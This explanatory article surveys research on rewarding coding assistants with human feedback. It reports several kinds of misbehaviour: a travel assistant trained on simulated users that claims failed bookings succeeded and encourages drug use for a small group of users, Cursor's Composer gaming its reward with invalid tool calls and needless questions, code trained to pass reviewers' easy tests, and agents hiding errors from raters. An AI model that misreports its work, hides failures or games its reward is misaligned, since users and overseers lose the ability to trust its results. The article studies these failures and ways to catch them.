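Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and its other evaluations looked good, as did A/B tests with a small number of users. OpenAI trusted these results over the testers. The A/B tests relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they mostly measured whether users liked the model and were unlikely to expose a fault that came from training it to be liked.

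OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. The update combined several changes, including some to ChatGPT's memory, and the company hasn't published a comparison that isolates the effect of the thumbs ratings. The episode therefore gives better evidence of how a flawed reward can pass a company's checks than of how much of the flattery came from user feedback. OpenAI has since said it will block a release over concerns about behaviour even when the A/B tests look good.

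### Training on simulated users

Simulated users let Williams and colleagues isolate the effect of feedback. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from language models playing the users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in each of four settings, and larger Gemma 2 models developed it too.

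The setting closest to a coding agent involved booking travel. The assistant called a booking tool that returned an error, and the user couldn't see the call. Simulated users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. A coding agent faces a similar situation when a command fails out of the user's sight.

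In a second setting, the assistant gave therapy-like advice, and only some users rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when these users made up just 2% of the total, the policy learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage the harmful behaviour, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. Average results would hardly reveal a problem confined to so few users. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

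Neither remedy solved the problem. Mixing in safety data had little effect on the harmful advice, even when it made up 75% of the training data, though it improved scores on the standard tests. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the policy from lying about successful bookings, but the policy learned to steer users away from booking instead, a behavior the filter was less likely to catch.

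Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users don't represent real users in every setting. Real people might punish a false booking confirmation much more severely once they arrived at the airport, though such feedback would come too late for training that rewards each conversation separately. The results show what a policy can learn if some users reward the wrong thing, but not how common such users are.

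### Coding products that train on live feedback

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes open software that turns users' decisions to accept or reject suggestions in a code editor into a reward, then uses that reward to update the model.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, already trains this way on a commercial scale. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, Cursor, March 2026) describes how the company updates its coding model, Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and adjusts the model. It then runs the new version through its standard evaluations and releases it if it finds no significant decline. A full cycle takes about five hours.

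In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses arrived 10.3% sooner. These are modest improvements in things that matter to users. But an edit may stay only because nobody has found the bug yet, and Jackson and colleagues don't report how often the edits were correct.

Cursor discloses two cases of reward hacking by Composer, its coding model. The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Suppose success scores 1 point and failure loses 1. On a task that Composer completes only 20% of the time, a genuine attempt scores an average of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while an invalid call loses nothing because the example is discarded. Composer learned to make invalid calls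 on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed the problem by counting those calls as failures.

The second case was harder to distinguish from good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward favoured questions even when they weren't useful. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

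Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk with live feedback but also harder to get away with, because real users who are trying to get work done will object. If the reward truly captures what users want, they write, raising it must improve the model. Both disclosed cases fit the claim that users will object, since the hacks left them without the code they had asked for. The claim that a higher reward means a better model depends on users knowing what they are getting. If Composer had learned to leave out the check on column names from the online shop example, the edits would have stayed in the codebase, and users would have seen nothing to complain about until someone attacked the shop.

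## Does training on human approval produce code that misleads its reviewers?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether human reviewers' approval can rise without a matching gain in code quality. They trained a coding model on a reward that imitated how reviewers check programs, then had reviewers check the model's programs. After training, reviewers approved more of the programs, but the model produced hardly any more working ones.

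### A reward built from reviewers' habits

Wen and colleagues used difficult algorithmic programming problems from a collection called APPS. Each problem has a description, a reference solution and a set of tests (34 on average), and they counted a program as correct only if it passed every test. They trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B, an open model, to imitate the reference solutions before starting reinforcement learning.

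No dataset of human judgements on these problems was large enough to train a reward model, so the team ran a pilot study to see how reviewers work. Reviewers often relied on simple tests, writing 2.4 per program on average, and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. To imitate this habit, the team gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest APPS tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. The simplest tests were those that the starting model's programs passed most often.

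This reward, based on two easy tests, had a correlation of 0.59 with reviewers' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between reviewers. The program's actual correctness, measured by the complete set of tests, predicted the verdicts less well, with a correlation of 0.49.

Ten students majoring in computer science or electronic engineering then reviewed the programs. The team had chosen them from 20 recruits after a trial that screened out people who were careless or appeared to be using ChatGPT. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own inputs. They didn't know whether a program came from the model before or after training, and nobody saw the same problem twice.

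Reviewers gave their confidence that each program was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and the team counted anything above 50% as approval. A fully confident verdict paid $9 if right and $1 if wrong, a partially confident one paid $4 if right and $2 if wrong, and "unsure" always paid $2. A reviewer with no idea whether a program was correct could therefore expect $5 from a fully confident guess. The team set the payments this way to discourage noncommittal answers, and warns against treating the confidence levels as probabilities. The payments didn't favour approval over rejection.

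### More approval, but little gain in correctness

The team ran the same kind of experiment on questions about long passages, using two reward models trained on human judgements. The table shows the results for all three rewards.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Reviewers' error rate | Incorrect answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
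| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

The last column shows the false positive rate on problems the model got wrong both before and after training. Correctness barely rose in any of the three experiments.

For code, the approval and error rates together show which mistakes became more common. As shares of all programs,

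approval = correct programs − correct programs rejected + incorrect programs accepted

errors = correct programs rejected + incorrect programs accepted

Approval rose by 14.3 points and errors by 14.4. If the share of correct programs had stayed exactly the same, accepted incorrect programs would have risen by 14.35 points and rejected correct programs by 0.05. Nearly all the additional errors were therefore incorrect programs that reviewers accepted.

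The size of the effect is uncertain because, judging by the sampling scheme, the false positive rate for code is based on roughly a hundred problems. Sampling error alone means the true increase could be anywhere from about 5 to 32 points. Nine of the ten reviewers made more mistakes after the model was trained, and a statistical test on their error rates gave a p-value of 0.049, just below the usual 0.05 threshold.

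Reviewers made more mistakes on the trained model's programs even though they tried at least as hard. They spent an average of 558 seconds on each program, compared with 540 before training, and wrote slightly more tests with more varied inputs. Both averages are close to the ten-minute limit, so reviewers with more time might have caught some of the bugs.

### How the programs changed

Before training, the model's incorrect programs typically failed the first test a reviewer wrote. After training, some incorrect programs passed all of the reviewer's three to five tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every reviewer-written test but only 26.8% of the APPS tests. The model's program for the same problem before training passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, but a reviewer could easily find its mistake because the mistake was in a short, separate function.

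Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict and exploit the tests people write. A simpler explanation is that it learned to pass easy tests in general, and reviewers also wrote easy tests. Under either explanation, a weakness in the reward carried over to human review, because the reviewers' tests played no part in training.

The trained model's incorrect programs also had fewer helper functions, more branches and more nested loops. Reviewers found them harder to read and relied more on running tests, which these programs often passed.

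Training also removed some common slips, which would normally be an improvement. Reviewers often began by looking for such slips, such as reading past the end of a list. In one problem, the program must determine whether a cinema clerk can give change to everyone in a queue. The starting model's program looked back at the previous two customers without checking that there were two, and the reviewer quickly rejected it. The trained model's program included the check. It passed all five tests the reviewer wrote, and the reviewer accepted it even though it was wrong. Fixing the slip had removed the clue that would have led the reviewer to reject the program.

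None of these changes requires the model to have an internal signal that its programs are wrong. The team also tried to detect the incorrect programs with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. A similar probe had earlier worked almost perfectly on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger. The team's probe did little better than guessing on the model trained with the two-test reward. This result would be expected if the model had no internal signal that its programs were wrong, but the probe may have tested for the wrong signal.

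### The dispute over missing context

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue that faults in the original study's training setup may have caused much of the reported effect. They found the problems while rerunning the study's code. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that feedback from users has caused misleading behaviour in real products. But they doubt that the study shows how strong this incentive is in ordinary RLHF with paid annotators.

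Their main objection concerns the reading questions. The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice, and reviewers had three minutes to check it against a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) on average. During training, however, the code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could score an argument only on how convincing it sounded.

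A model in this position can learn to argue well but not to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup with the general reward model, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose during training from 49%, about what guessing would give, to 72%. The reward also rose, so it was no longer rising while accuracy fell.

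In the summary of their critique, Chandna and colleagues attribute that pattern entirely to the missing context, but their own control experiment doesn't support this. When they kept the newer model and shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. Restoring the passages therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy, but the new model or one of the other changes had already removed the reward hacking.

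Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately. They argued that people with little time can't check a long article either, and that judges in earlier studies hadn't seen the whole text. They also said that truncation is common in popular training software, and that companies with less computing power than the leading labs may still face it. They maintain that the misleading behaviour was unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

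The reply is a reasonable defence of studying weak supervision. But as Chandna and colleagues point out, the paper never mentions these limits, and judges in the earlier work had other ways to check an argument. Real reviewers could consult the passage, even if they lacked time to read it all, while the reward model had nothing to check against. A developer who wanted correct answers would normally fix this before training.

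### What survives for code

Chandna and colleagues say less about the programming experiment in their critique. The training code cut prompts at 384 tokens, which shortened about 35% of them by one count and about 30% by another based only on the problem descriptions. It also capped the model's programs at 384 tokens, which they suggest may have encouraged dense code that people find harder to read. They did not rerun the programming experiment or either of the human studies, and they would be somewhat surprised if the length limits explained most of the effect on code.

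This objection applies most strongly to Wen and colleagues' evidence on readability. Helper functions take up tokens, so a model that loses reward whenever its program is cut off may learn to leave them out. The token cap is a weaker explanation for why incorrect programs passed the reviewers' tests, which the two-test reward explains directly.

For comparison, Wen and colleagues' original study also trained a model on all the APPS tests and had reviewers judge its answers to 160 of the 250 problems. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had with the two-test reward. Reviewers also became more confident and better calibrated on code.

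If both models had the same length limits, those limits alone can't explain why the two-test model misled people more. The paper doesn't state the limits for either model. Using the same settings would have been natural, but anyone relying on this comparison should check the training configuration.

Even identical limits could affect the two models differently. Suppose a problem description is cut off before an important condition. A program that ignores the condition might still pass the two simplest tests, but it will rarely pass all 34. The model trained on the two-test reward therefore learns to write plausible guesses for problems it can't fully see, while the model trained on the stricter reward learns almost nothing from those problems. Truncation could thus have enlarged the effect of the weak reward.

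A rise in the false positive rate isn't always a sign of harm. Suppose a model writes 40 correct programs, 10 that look right but are wrong, and 50 that are obviously broken. Reviewers accept the first two kinds, so they accept 10 of the 60 incorrect programs, or 17%. After training, the model writes 56 correct programs, 14 that only look right, and 30 that are obviously broken. Reviewers now accept 14 of the 44 incorrect programs, or 32%. But the model solves more problems, and 80% of accepted programs are still correct.

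The published figures for code look worse than this example because correctness barely rose. Chandna and colleagues measured the starting model's accuracy at 35%. If accuracy stayed at that level and the false positive rate before training was similar across all incorrect programs, the share of approved programs that worked fell from about 54% to about 40%.

A later experiment suggests that weak tests don't always have this effect. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained two versions of a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, on 250 short Python problems. One version was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per problem, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 per problem. Everything else was the same. After 400 training steps, both versions had improved on new problems, and the one trained on the larger set was ahead by only 0.20 points,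 with an upper confidence limit of 0.75 points.

The few original tests did reward incorrect programs. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set, and confirmed that about 48% were wrong. Most of the others failed because of faults in the additional tests or similar causes. But the share of rewarded programs that failed the larger set didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake. Zhang concludes that training selected errors the model already made and did not teach it new ways to exploit the tests.

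This selection could also explain why correctness barely rose on APPS. If a policy can't solve a problem, only incorrect programs can earn a reward on it, and training makes those programs more common. In Zhang's experiment, the model wrote a group of eight programs per problem at each step. In 11.9% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every program that passed them failed the larger set. The share was probably higher in Wen and colleagues' experiment, because the APPS problems are harder and the team chose the two easiest tests for each.

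The two results aren't directly comparable, since Zhang used smaller models, easier problems and no human reviewers. No one appears to have repeated the programming study with people, so its main measurement comes from ten students and one 7-billion-parameter model. The study is fairly good evidence that training on a reward based on reviewers' habits can make wrong programs harder for those reviewers to catch. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF, because nobody trained a reward model on human preferences between programs. The question-answering experiments used learned reward models, but those models had no access to the text needed to judge the answers.

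### When raters see only part of what happened

The student reviewers could read and run the whole program, but someone rating a coding agent, which runs commands and edits files, may see only a log or summary of its work. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyze what RLHF teaches a policy when raters lack information that the policy has.

In one model of RLHF, the rater sees an observation, such as a log, and considers what might have produced it. The rater then values the observation by averaging over those possibilities, weighted by how likely each one seems. With enough labels from such a rater, RLHF pushes the policy towards outcomes that look good to the rater.

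In one of their examples, an agent's task is to install Nvidia drivers and then CUDA, software for running programs on graphics cards. The agent can add `2>/dev/null` to a command, which discards error messages. If the log contains nothing about CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or tried it, failed and hid the error.

Some invented values show how hiding the error can pay. Suppose the rater thinks these two explanations are equally likely:

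| What happened | Real value | What the log shows | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | 6 | Success | 6 |
| Installation failed, error shown | −5 | Error | −5 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | −6 | Nothing | −3 |
| Installation skipped | 0 | Nothing | −3 |

Hiding an error is slightly worse than showing it because the problem becomes harder to fix. If installation succeeds half the time, an agent that shows errors earns an average reward of 0.5, and the rater also sees an average of 0.5. An agent that hides errors earns a true average of 0, but the rater sees an average of 1.5, so RLHF favours hiding them.

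The rater in this example allows for the possibility that a blank log conceals a failure. If the rater assigns that possibility probability p, a blank log is worth −6p and a visible error is worth −5. Hiding errors therefore gets the agent a better rating until p reaches 5/6. Even a rater who is 80% sure that a blank log means a hidden failure would reward the agent for hiding it.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The policy looks better to raters than the best policy would, and they overestimate its results by more than they would the best policy's. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. The travel assistant that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users behaved in much the same way when it claimed that failed bookings had succeeded.

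Partial information can also lead to *overjustification*, in which a policy sacrifices value to make its good work visible. In another example, an agent installs the Python library NumPy, and a successful installation normally leaves no message. Suppose a silent success is worth 6, a success with a long, distracting log is worth 5, and doing nothing is worth 0. A rater who thinks a blank log is equally likely to mean success or no attempt values it at 3. The agent therefore gains by producing the long log, although the rater would have preferred a silent success.

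Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these two faults must appear if RLHF settles on a policy that is truly worse than the best one, and the best policy doesn't look equally good to raters. The proof assumes unlimited labels and observations that depend only on what happened. The reasoning behind it is short. For any policy,

apparent value − real value = average overestimate − average underestimate

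The policy that RLHF selects looks better to raters than the truly best policy but is worse. Raters must therefore overestimate its work more than they do the best policy's, underestimate it less, or both.

The experiments are small simulations of these two installation tasks with an artificial rater. The policy's behaviour changed almost exactly where the theory predicted. This confirms the calculations but doesn't show how often real raters' beliefs fall on the wrong side of the threshold.

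The theory fits Wen and colleagues' study only loosely, because those reviewers had access to the code but lacked time and understanding. But if a reviewer in practice judges a program only by the results of three tests, those results act much like the log. Two programs that pass the same three tests look the same to the reviewer, so a reward based on the reviewer's verdict won't be higher for the one that also works on other inputs.

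If raters knew exactly how the current policy behaves, and reasoned perfectly about it, their average judgement would be right even when they saw nothing. The problem arises because their beliefs don't match the policy. Telling raters that the agent has started hiding errors would raise p, and above 5/6 hiding errors would no longer benefit the agent. But raters would also become more suspicious of silence when there were no errors to hide, which would encourage overjustification.

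Developers could instead try to correct for the rater's beliefs when they train the reward model. In Lang and colleagues' simulations, this produced the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, although they attributed one of the three to luck. The method requires developers to know what raters believe when they see each log, which is unrealistic for complex tasks. Some information may also be impossible to recover. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent discarded error messages, so developers cannot learn from any number of labels whether raters would object to the command that discards them.

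*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes a simpler change for some cases, which is to train the reward model only on what the rater saw. A reward model trained on records that pair a hidden error with a favourable label may learn to reward hidden errors. If it is trained on only the blank log, it can't learn this, and it might later score complete records more accurately than the rater could. The paper presents this as a theoretical possibility.

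## What makes the human signal more reliable?

A rater who sees a blank log has to guess what an agent did. Developers can reduce the guesswork by running the code and showing the rater what happens. They can also point out likely bugs, hire more or better-qualified raters, clean up the labels afterwards, or replace raters with automatic tests. These fixes correct different errors, so a developer who picks the wrong one can spend a lot of money and get labels that are as misleading as before.

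### Running the code

Some mistakes, such as a web page menu that never opens, are hard to see in a program's code but obvious when it runs. *BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website where people compare running programs. A user types a request, and two anonymous models each write a program. The site runs both in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do little damage. It shows the results only when both are ready, so a faster model gains no advantage. Before voting, the user can click through a web page, play a game, or edit the code and run it again.

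Over five months in 2025, the site collected 14,123 conversations with ten models. The team dropped conversations with only one exchange or no executed code, which left 4,731 votes. Most users were unpaid visitors, and 15 were volunteers with programming expertise.

The team then used the votes to build BigCodeReward, a test for judge models. Fifteen language models predicted whether the user had preferred the first answer, the second or neither. Each did so once from the code alone and once with the results of running it, such as logs and screenshots. The table shows how often some of the models matched the user's vote.

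| Judge | Code only | With execution results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| GLM-4.5V | 53.0% | 55.2% |
| InternVL3-38B | 55.9% | 48.0% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

Thirteen of the 15 judges improved, by 1.7 to 9.2 points. The two InternVL3 models got worse, which Zhuo and colleagues take as a sign that some models handle a mixture of text and images unreliably. The 13 judges that improved gained an average of 13.7 points on diagrams and 3.4 on web pages. In the published figures, they gained an average of 6.8 points on problem solving and 5.4 on games, although the researchers describe the gains as smaller for problem solving.

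The experiment measures how well judges agree with people, all of whom voted after the code ran. Judges therefore predicted the votes better when they had seen more of what the voters saw. Zhuo and colleagues argue, plausibly, that people need to run code to judge it reliably, but they have no votes from people who only read the code. To measure how running code affects human labels, researchers would have to show one group the code and another the running program, then check both groups' judgments against known answers.

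Agreement with users is also different from correctness. The online shop function with the SQL injection vulnerability works for a customer with an ordinary name, so watching it run wouldn't change most people's votes.

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) tested judges against known answers. They took 310 competition problems from APPS, the collection that Wen and colleagues used, and paired each reference solution with a GPT-4 program that failed. Judge models reading the code chose the correct program 26% to 42% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

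A score that far below 50% is a sign of systematic error. Every correct program in the set came from the original collection and every incorrect one from GPT-4, so a judge that favoured GPT-4's style would keep choosing wrongly. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the judges, also OpenAI models, may prefer text like their own. They don't separate this explanation from other differences in style.

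The researchers then gave the judges a tool that could write tests and run the programs. One model decided whether the tool would help, the tool checked each program, and a model used the tool's conclusions to make the final choice. Accuracy rose to about 71% or 72%, even for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had scored 31% without the tool. The judges are older models, and newer ones would probably do better from the text alone, but the experiment shows that running code can overcome a strong preference for the wrong program.

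Even with the tool for running code, judges still chose wrong more than a quarter of the time. On a set of simple coding problems, the stronger judges were already right more than 97% of the time without it. There, the tool lowered accuracy by up to nine points, perhaps because running code introduced new errors. Running code therefore seems most useful when a judge is often wrong without it.

Raters also have to choose which inputs to test. The students in Wen and colleagues' study could run every program, but they mostly tried simple inputs. A project could give raters a list of unusual inputs, such as an empty list or a name with an apostrophe, so they don't have to think of them in the few minutes available.

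### Critique models that point out bugs

A list of suspected bugs could help a rater who doesn't know where to look. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to write such lists. Given a request and a program, it quoted parts of the program and explained what was wrong with them.

For most of the training data, OpenAI's contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in code review. The researchers also asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered program. OpenAI used these rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

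Planting the bugs gave contractors a known problem to look for in each critique. When the team used only unaltered programs, contractors agreed less about which critique was better, and the resulting critics performed much worse.

McAleese and colleagues compared the critics with reviewers from the same pool of contractors who produced ChatGPT's training data. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. They could run the code and look things up. Yet both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs. The researchers attribute this mainly to the reviewers' shorter lists of comments, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

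Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, but 63% of the time on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made itself. Raters had already caught every natural bug in that set, so these bugs were probably easier than average for people to find. The planted bugs may have favoured CriticGPT, because it had trained on many like them.

Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some and occasionally added their own. Their reviews covered more of the serious problems than reviews written without help, but no more than CriticGPT's did alone. They improved on CriticGPT's reviews by removing mistakes, since CriticGPT alone reported many more imaginary or trivial bugs than unaided reviewers did. Reviewers working with it reported fewer of these than CriticGPT but more than unaided reviewers. A critic that makes more claims catches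 more real bugs but also raises more false alarms, and the researchers didn't know which balance would produce the best training data.

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that one rater had called "flawless", most of which contained no code. When it reported a problem, a second person looked at the answer and the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers to a similar degree. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, so the gap reflects both its ability to find bad answers and the effect of showing people what was wrong.

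A critic could make the most difference to preference labels when only a minority of raters would find the bug without help. In the earlier example of plain working programs and tidy buggy ones, the reward model ranks the buggy program higher if fewer than about 44% of raters spot the bug. A critic that raised this share from 40% to 60% would reverse the ranking, as long as it didn't also lead raters to think the working program was broken.

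McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether labels made with a critic produce a better coding model, because the experiment would have been too expensive. They warn that a critic could remove some human biases and add new ones. If it consistently criticized short programs, for example, it would push all the raters in the same direction.

### What came after CriticGPT

OpenAI later built a reviewer for everyday engineering work. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes CriticGPT as designed for simpler tasks and unsuitable for practical use. CriticGPT saw one short program at a time, while the new reviewer, trained as part of GPT-5-Codex, can search a whole project and run its code. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5 found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms with this access than when it saw only the changed lines.

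The team made the reviewer report fewer bugs on purpose, since engineers ignore a tool that wastes their time. It describes the value of a comment roughly as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves 30 minutes, checking any comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment that is 70% likely to be correct saves a net 21 − 10 − 3 = 8 minutes on average. At 40%, the net is 12 − 10 − 6 = −4 minutes, so the reviewer should leave it out. The break-even point is 50%.

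Trębacz and colleagues say that training calls for a different balance, in which automatic checks used as a reward catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise more false alarms. They warn against using the same reviewer for both jobs, because a coding model trained to get its approval might write overly cautious code.

Inside OpenAI, engineers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This only roughly measures accuracy, because people can act on a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one. Engineers acted on 46% of comments when the coding agent Codex had written all the code, and 53% when people had written it. The team concludes that the reviewer is similarly effective on both. But in a separate test on known bugs, reducing the reviewer's time to think lowered its performance more on model-written code than on code written by people.

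The reviewer and the coding agent are the same underlying model, so they may overlook the same bugs. The team has no direct way to measure this. It also worries that engineers will treat a clean review as proof that code is safe.

### When help makes raters less careful

Raters can also rely too much on a critic. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied this in fact-checking, using 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people recruited online and 80.6% for a majority vote of about five of those people.

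People were still useful where the AI was unsure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI was right 60.5% of the time. Giving only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain is small because it comes from only 15% of the sentences, and it may be slightly overstated because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same data.

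The researchers then tried ten ways of helping people with these difficult sentences. Showing the search results and quotations the AI had found, without its verdict, worked best and raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Showing the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence made people trust it too much. The benefits faded as raters gained practice, and the more leading kinds of help became harmful for experienced raters.

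*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar limit on 122 questions that an AI model was unsure about. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on the questions the model got right. On the 76 it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

Neither study used code, but programming makes it unusually easy to show evidence without giving a verdict. A critic can give the rater an input and the program's output. If it claims that a median function fails on 1, 2, 3, 4, the rater can run the function and see whether it returns the correct median, 2.5. If the critic says only that the function is "not robust", the rater has to trust it or review the code from scratch.

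### More raters or better raters?

Extra votes correct random mistakes but can't reveal a bug that most raters miss. The best number of raters per item also depends on what developers want to learn.

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed work on this question, which *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) summarizes. The study simulated comparisons between two models of known quality and measured how reliably different designs identified the better one. The designs ranged from 100 to 50,000 items and from 1 to 500 raters per item. The simulations imitated real ratings of toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive language and tweets about jobs.

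Adding items generally helps more than adding raters when measuring how often a model matches the majority verdict. Capturing the range of opinion on each item may require more than ten raters, and the usual one to five are often too few. With the right balance of items and raters, about 1,000 ratings in total could be enough.

A short calculation shows why more items help when estimating an average. Suppose a project buys B ratings and collects K on each item. If *b* is the variance between items and *w* the variance between raters on the same item, the variance of the overall average is

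(K · b + w) / B

With *b* and *w* equal, five ratings per item give three times the variance of one rating per item, for the same money. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) likewise found that system rankings were consistently more stable with one rating on each of *n* documents than with two ratings on each of half as many.

An average hides disagreement on individual items, however. If developers are evenly split over whether a function has too many comments, three raters will all agree by chance a quarter of the time, but ten will do so only once in 512 cases. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) finds that, for a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item can make a comparison more reproducible than collecting fewer. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator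 Modeling* (2026), accounting for raters' personal habits raised the best number of raters per item from 9 to 20 on one dataset and from 40 to 100 on another.

These studies are about evaluating finished models, and none used code or trained a reward model. For preference labels, they suggest spending most of the budget on a wide variety of programs and using large panels of raters only for questions of taste, such as how much explanation people want.

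Expertise matters when the right answer depends on knowledge that few raters have. In the online shop example, 30% of raters notice the SQL injection and 37% of labels favour the safe program. A majority of 25 such raters would choose that program only about 9% of the time. One specialist who notices nine in ten vulnerabilities, but otherwise judges as the other raters do, would choose it 91% of the time and so be better value at almost any plausible pay.

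Finding that specialist is hard because years of experience were a poor guide to how many defects reviewers found in the studies by Tufano and colleagues and by Braz and colleagues. A project could instead test applicants on programs with planted bugs, like those OpenAI used to train CriticGPT, and record which kinds of bugs each person catches. It could then send database code to people who have shown they can find SQL injection. The project would also learn which kinds of bugs nobody on the staff can catch, and could find another way to check for them.

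### Curating labels with people and models

Public datasets contain tens of millions of preference pairs, far more than specialists could check. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) combined a small amount of careful human work with automatic relabelling of the rest. They gathered 40 million pairs on many subjects and kept 26 million to train reward models of up to 8 billion parameters.

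People first checked a set of pairs under strict rules. They had to use a search engine to check factual claims and have a language model run the code when its correctness was in question. They could consult language models but remained responsible for the verdict. HelpSteer3's raters, by contrast, could not use AI tools and did not have to run the code.

The team trained a reward model, tested it on the checked pairs and then retrieved similar unverified pairs, taking more where the model did worse. For each pair the model got wrong, the team retrieved eight. For each pair where it gave the right answer a probability *p* above 50%, the team retrieved 8 × (1 − *p*), rounded up, which gives one new pair at 90% and four at 60%. Language models labelled the new pairs after seeing similar examples that people had checked. After eight rounds, the team used the resulting reward models to filter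 the remaining millions of pairs.

An experiment on the first round compared three versions of the human work. The scores are averages over several tests of reward models.

| How people checked the labels | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No additional checking | 71.0 | – |
| Conversation and two answers only | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| With notes on what a good answer needs | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Full rules, with search, language models and code execution | 74.2 | +3.2 |

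The first gain could be noise, since the experiment's three datasets already produced scores up to 0.6 points apart. In a related test, relabelling by language models without human examples gained only 0.1 points. People therefore seem to have contributed little by simply looking again, and much more when they had instructions and tools. The experiment changed several tools at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of running code.

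Curation also reduced the preference for style. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, where style favours the wrong answer, the team's previous reward model of this size scored 49.3%, while the new one scored 86.5%. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the starting model.

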